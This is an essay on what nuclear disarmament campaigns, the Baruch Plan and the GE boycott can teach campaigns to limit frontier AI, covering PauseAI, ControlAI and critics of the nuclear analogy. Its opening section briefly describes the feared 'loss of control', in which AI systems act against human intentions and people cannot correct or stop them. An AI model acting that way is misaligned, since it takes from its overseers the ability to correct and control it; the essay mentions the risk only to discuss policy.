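# How nuclear weapons and frontier AI differ, and what the differences mean for AI advocacy

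## Nuclear campaigns, frontier AI and the comparison between them

Nuclear weapons explode by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme, and dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Campaigners have pressed governments ever since to stop testing nuclear weapons, build fewer of them or give them up. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Since about 2023, a much smaller set of campaigns has formed to limit that work. Its members often follow the example of the nuclear movements, which also wanted rival powers to jointly limit something that might destroy them both. How useful that example is depends on how much the nuclear movements achieved and how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

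### The basic terms

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a state must either concentrate that isotope in an enrichment plant or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide, so much of nuclear arms control consists of monitoring them and counting the missiles and bombers that carry the weapons. This is called verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

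An AI company trains a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute; the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, the model is an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

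The campaigners mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. They think building it could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Much of their planning allows for a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a greater future danger clear.

Nuclear and AI campaigners both talk about an inside game and an outside game. The inside game is using access to decision-makers to influence them, by briefing ministers, drafting bills, or taking a job in a ministry or company. The outside game is putting public pressure on the same people through marches, petitions, elections and the press.

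### Three waves of nuclear protest

The historian Lawrence Wittner (2009), in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, counts three waves of protest. The first began within months of Hiroshima. Scientists who had worked on the bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lobbied politicians and explained the weapon to the public. Pacifists, advocates of world government and survivors of the two bombings joined them. Albert Einstein said in 1946 that diplomats would ultimately depend on decisions made in "the village square". The scientists wanted civilians rather than the military to run atomic energy in the United States, and Congress agreed that year. They also wanted an international body to control it, but the American proposal for one, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save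 the World*, says this wave lasted only a few years before fear of the Soviet Union outgrew fear of nuclear war.

Hydrogen bombs revived the movement against nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tested them in the open air in the 1950s, and radioactive fallout drifted far from the test sites. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists the groups that formed in response: the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and several Commonwealth countries, Gensuikyo in Japan, the Struggle Against Atomic Death in West Germany, and Women Strike for Peace and the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States. All of them demanded an end to testing. The American, British and Soviet governments suspended their tests in 1958, resumed them a few years later, and in 1963 signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear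 explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the number of tests rose after ratification, as Meyer points out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit antiballistic missiles, which were meant to shoot down incoming warheads, after a smaller American campaign against the missiles.

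Relations between the superpowers worsened again at the end of the 1970s, and both sides were adding weapons. In 1980 a young American defence researcher, Randall Forsberg, and several peace groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal became known as the nuclear freeze. On 12 June 1982 a crowd filled Central Park in New York to support it. A photograph caption in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a history of the movement, puts the crowd at about 750,000; Wittner says nearly a million. Nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that year approved it. In Western Europe, millions marched against the cruise and Pershing II missiles that the United States planned to station there, and against the Soviet SS-20s already facing them, but NATO still installed its missiles in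 1983.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to scrap all of these missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The START treaty of 1991 cut their long-range weapons too. In the first half of the 1980s, American activists also fought individual weapons in Congress. The Air Force wanted 200 of the new MX missiles, each with ten warheads. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) describes how a coalition of peace groups, ranchers, churches and taxpayers' organisations helped to hold the number to 50. In 1992 Congress cut off money for nuclear tests, and the United States had still not resumed them when Cortright wrote about the subject for the Kroc Institute (2025).

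The American movement against nuclear weapons has been mostly dormant since the Cold War ended, according to Heaney's study of activism and political parties. Campaigners elsewhere won a United Nations treaty that bans the weapons. Seventy countries had ratified it by early 2024, according to Inkstick's *Strangelove Days*, but none of them had nuclear weapons. Nine countries still hold about 12,000 nuclear weapons, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s.

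### How much the protesters achieved

Protest came before most of these agreements, but that alone does not show that it caused them. Its influence is most disputed in the case of Ronald Reagan. When he took office in 1981, he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated, yet he signed the INF Treaty as president.

In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner gives the movement most of the credit. In April 1982, a few weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A president may say such things to calm public opposition, so a private remark is better evidence. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating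 all nuclear weapons. Cortright adds that Reagan had softened before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so Gorbachev's reforming leadership cannot be the whole explanation.

Against this, Luke Griffith (2025), reviewing *Dreams for a Decade*, Stephanie Freeman's history of the anti-nuclear movements, finds that the book exaggerates activists' influence on the superpowers' arms control policies. The Reagan administration rejected the freeze and held throughout to the "zero option", the removal of both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles. It stationed new missiles in Europe and later gave them up in exchange for the removal of the Soviet ones. It also had a military reason to want the INF Treaty, since the Soviet missiles threatened Western bases. Even Vivek Thangam, who reviewed the book favourably, calls some of its evidence circumstantial. The treaty is hard to use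 as proof for either side of this debate, because European marchers had also protested against both sets of missiles and could say in 1987 that NATO had come round to their position.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who worked in the freeze movement as a student and then spent years testing whether it had mattered, gives the most convincing account. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that protest had real influence over what governments put on the agenda and very little over the terms they then negotiated. President Eisenhower was open to arms control in the 1950s but had his own ideas about it, and protest at home and abroad moved a halt to testing to the top of the list. Reagan wanted to finish a large weapons programme before talking to the Soviet Union, but pressure from the freeze led his officials to begin talks earlier than they had intended.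 Protest then had little influence on the details until a finished treaty reached the Senate, when outside groups could help again. An earlier statistical analysis, Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Griffith's facts about the contents of the INF Treaty fit this account. So do the movement's most tangible American wins, over the MX and over testing, where legislators were voting on money and had constituents to answer to.

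Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) estimated that protest raised the probability of Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the treaties which followed by 5 to 15. Knopf's work would lead one to expect a smaller effect on the treaties. The paper also estimated that protest raised the probability of Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons by 5 to 15 points, and of Sweden giving up its weapons programme by 1 to 15.

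The figures deserve little weight and are best read as one sympathetic person's quick guesses. Harrison, who disclosed having taken part in AI protests, spent two to four hours on each case. Harrison first calculated influence as 100 per cent minus the chance that the restraint would have come about anyway. One reader objected that this overstated the effect by an unknown amount, because it assumed that an event which happened had been certain to happen, and Harrison rewrote the definition. Another reader doubted that any of the cases carried over to AI, where companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and governments see a race they must win. Harrison replied that the fossil fuel, nuclear power and biotechnology industries had been formidable too.

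### Why the waves rose and fell

Anti-nuclear marches did not rise and fall with the danger of nuclear war, and Meyer's explanation starts with insiders. Most of the time, experts who disagree about nuclear policy trust that they will get a hearing and that the government will avoid gross mistakes, so they argue in private. When a faction loses and sees no way to recover, it turns to the public. Meyer takes this from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers in a fight have an interest in bringing in new people. The occasion may be a new weapon, such as the hydrogen bomb or the MX, a danger that people have only just grasped, such as fallout, or a break in policy, such as the American withdrawal from arms talks. Some activists are always at work, and a movement needs them when an opening comes, but Meyer thinks that these changes in weapons, awareness and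 policy explain more of a movement's size than anything its organisers invent.

Once the public is listening, the movement gathers around a demand short enough to fit on a placard, such as "Ban the bomb", rather than the terms of a verified treaty. A short demand also lets people with different goals campaign together. In the 1960s, some opponents of antiballistic missiles wanted to keep nuclear deterrence stable, while others in the same campaign hoped to end the arms race altogether. Meyer writes that popular campaigns tend to falter when somebody has to fill in the details.

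Nuclear campaigns decline when they partly succeed. Officials open talks or change their language, the demand seems less urgent, and the broad coalition becomes hard to hold together even though the problem remains. The freeze movement shrank as Reagan moderated his rhetoric, while the military budget kept rising and the United States deployed its missiles in Europe. Meyer argues that arms control has protected the arms race from its opponents, because a government that is negotiating can say it wants what the protesters want.

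Cortright, who took part in the movement, disputes that it collapsed. Cortright says the activists moved from the streets to Congress, where a weekly meeting of lobbyists could call on people in hundreds of districts, and that 1986 was a high point for the growth of groups such as SANE. Much of the disagreement is about whether lobbying counts as part of the movement. Either way, a campaign that wins a concession should expect its crowds to shrink, and it needs an organisation that can carry on without them.

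Meyer also warns against judging movements by whether they achieved their slogans. The campaigns never got the bomb banned, but with extraordinary effort they won what Meyer calls "modest" gains: a few treaties, and fewer missiles than the planners wanted, built more slowly. Leaders seldom credit protesters for a change of policy, so historians have to look for changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

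### The AI campaigns and their critics

People worried about advanced AI have mostly tried to influence it from inside institutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes their safety work in the companies, government and think tanks, and lists their achievements: President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support American candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who do not. Meyer would expect setbacks like these to push insiders to seek public support.

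PauseAI has gone further than any other group in seeking a mass movement. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 paper by two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, reports that the group had a presence in more than 15 countries and had spent under $600,000 in three years. Its largest protest, which they believed was the largest on AI safety up to then, drew 300 people in London. The 1982 nuclear disarmament rally in Central Park drew about 2,500 times as many.

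Da Rui and Fournes argue that legislators already get good briefings but lack a reason to act on them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Their five conditions for a pause include a visible public mandate and a consensus among elites that pausing is the responsible course. Meyer's history suggests that any such consensus would come late, because nuclear protest grew when elites were divided.

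ControlAI works more closely with lawmakers. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, puts the risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war" and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence anywhere. The group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign. It also builds some pressure from outside by helping members of the public write to their representatives.

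Two older non-profits are known mainly for public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies signed it. The statement didn't propose a particular policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could sign it.

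Some people who share the fear oppose a movement. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer, expects crude slogans to dominate it and confuse the policy debate, and thinks association with "perceived crackpot protesters" will hurt serious organisations. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US agrees that there is some danger. Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States as the green movement grew, and De Simone wants to avoid the same happening to AI "at all costs".

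Others think the premise is wrong. Yann LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. He shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists now warning that it does. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people keeping control by fairly ordinary means. They oppose policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation because they think keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope with its failures. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has argued for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. People who hold any of these views would see large drawbacks and little benefit in a pause, however well its advocates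 had studied the nuclear freeze campaign.

For those who do accept the premise, AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that bear on what a campaign should do:

- Governments commissioned and owned the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.
- Ordinary people had no use for a warhead, while they use AI at work and at home and investors expect to profit from it.
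- The freeze named three activities and a class of weapons that everyone could recognise, and no equally plain line separates dangerous AI from the rest.
- Inspectors can count missiles and keep account of fissile material, but much of what matters about an AI model is software.
- A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, whereas model weights can spread as a file and better methods let later developers do the same work with less computation.
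- The atomic scientists who gave the warning in 1945 had built the bomb for a government at war, and many of those who now warn about AI have worked for, founded or still run the companies that sell it.
- A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own, whereas loss of control is a danger that comes from the AI system itself.
- Every nuclear campaign came after Hiroshima, and AI campaigners are asking for limits before any comparable catastrophe.

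## Testing whether a nuclear lesson carries over

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons can ruin one lesson and leave another untouched. Uranium is radioactive and software isn't, which matters a great deal to an inspector and not at all to someone trying to hold a coalition together. Campaigners therefore get little from asking whether AI is like nuclear weapons in general. They can test each lesson separately, in five steps:

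1. State the lesson as advice that somebody could follow or ignore.
2. Name the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that made the nuclear campaign or policy succeed or fail.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
4. Check whether each condition holds for AI.
5. Keep the lesson if the conditions hold, change it if only some do, and drop it if the mechanism cannot work without the missing ones.

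The second step is usually the hardest. Historians still disagree about how much protest influenced Reagan, so any lesson drawn from the INF Treaty is uncertain for the same reason.

People who don't ask what caused a nuclear outcome sometimes reject its lesson because of an irrelevant difference. Nuclear coalitions, for example, shrank once officials opened talks. This requires a broad coalition and a government that can offer it half of what it wants. An AI campaign could easily have both, so the many civilian uses of AI are no reason to ignore the warning.

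Others apply a nuclear lesson to AI because the two cases look alike on the surface. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hassabis responded by calling for an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Such an agency would work for AI only if it had something to track, as the IAEA tracks nuclear material, and if governments let its inspectors in. That two scientists worry about their inventions is not evidence of whether either condition can be met.

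### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, including Cold War arms races and deterrence. Hatz excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. These criteria would exclude many short essays that simply reject the comparison, so the review can't be used to estimate what share of experts find the comparison useful.

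Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a powerful technology and the first attempts to control it. The second is strategy between rival powers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could attack the data centres it depends on. The third is international institutions and treaties, for which scholars very often look to the IAEA as a model. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where scholars study how governments license nuclear plants, assign liability for accidents and learn from near misses. Early studies mostly covered the 1940s, while many recent ones cover the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the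 most relevant comparison shifts before researchers can finish studying it.

Scholars use the comparison for several purposes that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts, as Eoghan Stafford and colleagues did when they combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races. They found that spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Others look for warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and warned AI developers not to leave safety research until just before they achieve powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind. The comparison also widens the range of options people will discuss. American officials once seriously considered giving an international body control of a whole technology, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar idea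 for AI as absurd.

These uses need different amounts of support. A concept only has to be clear and fit the new case. A caution has to pass the five-step test like any other lesson. Ord's warning, for example, holds only if AI secrets leak about as readily as atomic ones did. A bold precedent can persuade people to consider a proposal, but it is not evidence that the proposal would work, and the boldest nuclear plans failed.

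### The case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, think that basing AI policy on the nuclear comparison is a mistake. The most important use of nuclear technology, they argue, is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. They also describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They see nothing comparable in AI, and do not think advanced chips will fill that role for long.

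Horowitz and Kahn's last argument is that AI's strategic value rises continuously with performance, so a country that is behind still gains from each improvement. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. Non-proliferation therefore had one clear step to prevent, and AI has no equivalent step. They would rather adapt existing kinds of institutions, such as drug regulators and the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, had also recommended the drug regulator as a model.

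This is a strong argument against trying to control AI as a whole the way governments control nuclear material, but a weaker one against a campaign to stop superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case having it or not would matter much as it does with the bomb. But they call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept", and add that AI is valuable to states long before that point. Campaigners who rely on the superintelligence exception still have to deal with this earlier value, because each step towards superintelligence may bring in money or military advantage, whereas a partly built bomb is useless.

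A related difference is a bigger obstacle to repeating the nuclear freeze with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but they see no obvious plateau of that kind for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have stopped building in 1982 and still had enough weapons to deter the other. A government that expects every advance in AI to make it stronger has more to lose by stopping.

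Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering American policy off course when the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons still finds the comparison useful for showing the risk of leaving enormous decisions to one person.

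The Manhattan Project is a poor model for other reasons too. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that private companies, not the government, hold most of the money and intellectual property in AI. The wartime race was also partly imaginary. The Americans feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after advisers said a bomb would take three or four years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to hurry should first find out what the rival is doing.

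Campaigners for AI limits have their own reason to be wary of nuclear analogies, which may reassure their audience. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks people find historical analogies consoling because they know how the stories ended. In this telling, governments managed the nuclear arms race. An activist who recounts how protesters helped to prevent a nuclear war may leave an audience feeling that such dangers tend to pass.

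### Two replies

Hatz replies that many critics assume the only purpose of a comparison is to find a policy to copy, when the differences can also teach us that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the comparison worthless, but a weaker one to Horowitz and Kahn. They worry that policymakers will try to copy nuclear policies, and their essay reads like one of the cautions that Hatz values.

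The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, challenges what critics of the analogy say about nuclear technology. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero made the usual claim in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin*, 2024). They wrote that "there remain hard lines between peaceful and military use" of nuclear technology, because a power station can run without the bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium extraction that a weapon requires. They argued that AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

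Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. Governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the controls they could agree on, even where stricter ones were available. The planners of 1946 first drew the line in the wrong place. Oppenheimer and his colleagues believed they could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, making it useless for bombs and safe to leave with national governments. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this proved technically impossible.

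Röhrlich is right that a technology does not need an obvious dividing line from the start. This helps AI campaigners only partly, because nuclear negotiators could argue over measurable things, such as how far a plant had enriched its uranium, and people who want to limit AI still have to find measures that would work as well.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946, the failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a good test case for the five steps. The lesson to test is to propose international control early, before rivals have the technology and have settled into a race.

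The plan grew out of a report that the State Department commissioned in January 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. They didn't believe inspections alone would be enough, so they wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's fissionable raw materials and have a monopoly on all work with military applications. National governments could still run power stations on the denatured fuel. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left far behind if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, more than on immediate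 punishment.

President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch added automatic punishment for violations and removed Security Council members' right to veto that punishment. He returned mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States promised to eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb.

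Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and all existing ones destroyed within three months. National courts would punish violators, and the veto would stay in place. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it.

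The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that its only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could still walk away and keep its bombs. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and so where to bomb them. It was reasonable to fear an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe list American generals who favoured a preventive one in those years, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

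Better terms might not have secured Soviet agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that Soviet diplomacy had aims other than reaching an agreement. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. Within a month the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had added permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, with Stalin's approval. The historian David Holloway, who introduces the documents, thinks Stalin wanted a respectable alternative that would deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

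The Americans were hardly more committed. They were sending their soldiers home, and OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says they would not give up the bomb without adequate controls while Soviet troops threatened Europe. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost hope of a deal and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it.

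### Which of the conditions AI shares

An early proposal can work if the leading country has something to offer, if officials and the public are willing to consider a drastic step, and if rivals still think they would gain more from a deal than from a race. In 1946, the American monopoly on the bomb, the secrecy around it, and the shock of the war affected the chances of such a proposal working.

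The monopoly allowed the United States to make an offer no other country could. It also made the offer look like a trap, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop while it was behind. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have been easier between equals. A RAND study that Hatz reviewed likewise argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The United States leads in AI but has no monopoly. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. A deal that froze the American lead would therefore leave China less far behind than the Soviet Union would have been in 1946, but China would still have reason to be suspicious of it.

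Ownership also differs. Truman could have given away American bombs because the government owned them, but a president today would need legal power over AI companies before giving away their technology. LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first.

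AI has no real counterpart to the post-war shock. In 1946 people had just lived through a world war and seen two cities destroyed, and governments were already building new international institutions. That helped to put a radical plan before the United Nations ten months after Hiroshima, but not to get it adopted. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA, a much weaker body than Oppenheimer had wanted, opened only in 1957. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. A similar shock would not by itself win AI campaigners an agreement.

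Of the problems that could happen again, secrecy did the most damage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said after the war that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Secrecy rules had kept doubts about the long estimate from a proper hearing, and Truman had come to believe that the American monopoly would last. A government that expects to stay ahead for decades sees little need to make concessions.

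Writing in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed secrecy among the differences between the two cases, because AI research was international and largely public. The leading American companies now publish much less about how they build their best models. Governments once again depend on a few insiders to tell them how long a lead will last, and some of those insiders will profit from the answer. Campaigners who want an early agreement have good reason to press for independent experts to see the evidence.

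### What is left of "propose international control early"

Part of the lesson carries over to AI. It is still worth having a detailed plan ready, because officials may be open to one only for a short time. Oppenheimer's group was able to finish its report by March 1946 because scientists had been working on the idea since 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr took it to Churchill and Roosevelt. Some arms control specialists are now applying the same reasoning to AI. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative to bring governments, companies and security experts together before today's choices limit what they can do later.

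The order of the steps needs as much thought as the timing. A plan in which China opened its data centres to inspectors while American companies kept training larger models would repeat Baruch's mistake. Both sides would have to give something up in the first stage, and neither should be worse off if the other then withdrew.

The case for a single world authority is weaker. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The later success of more limited nuclear agreements supports this, but one failure cannot show that every world authority would fail. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against learning too much from the outcome of a single case, because one large shock could have changed that outcome. One historian has speculated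 that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Each side's reactions to the proposed stages and inspections are better evidence than the final vote.

AI campaigners can also misread the Soviet refusal. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity, and calls the surrender of such power in arms control "largely symbolic". For Stalin, giving up that power would have meant showing a rival with atomic bombs where to aim them. If governments refuse to limit AI because they fear similar exposure, more dignified wording won't persuade them, and campaigners will need terms that make agreeing less dangerous.

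## Choosing whom to press: companies or governments

Campaigners against nuclear weapons knew to press governments, which ordered the weapons, paid for them and decided how many to keep. In democracies, those governments also had to face voters. With frontier AI, unelected executives at a few companies decide what to train and when to release it.

Gibbons compares these executives to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, while the harm from releasing an AI model would come later, as people used it maliciously. In both cases, much depends on one person's judgement. Members of Congress have proposed bills to stop presidents from using nuclear weapons first on their own authority, and polls find most Americans uncomfortable with this power. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to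 agree to a launch.

The comparison between presidents and AI companies works better for releasing a model than for building one. A president can launch missiles alone but needs Congress to fund them, whereas AI companies can pay for a new model without a legislature's approval. The companies have some internal checks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a designated officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, and the board must approve any change to the rules. But these people all work for the company or oversee it, so outsiders who object to their decisions can't vote them out.

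### The boycott of General Electric

Private companies also worked on nuclear weapons. General Electric (GE), which most Americans knew for its light bulbs and refrigerators, had done so since the Manhattan Project. Its main nuclear weapons contracts grew from $2.2 billion in 1980 to $6.8 billion in 1986, according to figures in Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988). The figures came from INFACT, a Boston group that had already run a six-year boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula.

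INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey, explained why the group targeted GE in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001). The group began in 1984 with a dozen weapons makers, narrowed them to three, and settled on GE because it was involved in more nuclear weapons systems than any other company. GE also had a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on its board. The company said it was only delivering what the government ordered, but INFACT thought GE's lobbyists helped produce those orders.

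The boycott began on 12 June 1986, four years to the day after the Central Park rally. Unions, religious groups and health associations joined it, and some GE stockholders supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. INFACT says that four million people eventually took part. Most of them could only refuse to buy products like light bulbs and refrigerators, so the group also targeted hospitals, where a single order could be worth millions. It asked doctors and church-run hospitals to buy scanners from GE's competitors, and GE's medical sales staff had to defend the company's weapons work. In March 1992 INFACT's film about the company, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award, and its director called for the boycott before a television audience of millions.

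*Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (Diagnostic Imaging, 1992) reported INFACT's list of 34 hospitals that had bought $43 million of equipment elsewhere. Mulvey later put the documented loss at $75 million or more, and the true loss in the hundreds of millions. GE's revenue was about $60 billion a year, so the documented loss over the whole boycott was roughly 0.125 per cent of one year's sales. GE still took the boycott seriously. It trained its staff to respond, and its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to talk to religious orders that supported the boycott. According to FAIR's *The GE Boycott*, a producer at NBC, which GE owned, asked a boycott expert to name the biggest boycott in the country and, when told it was the one against GE, replied, "We can't do that one."

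In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division, which made its nuclear weapons components, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when the sale went through the following April.

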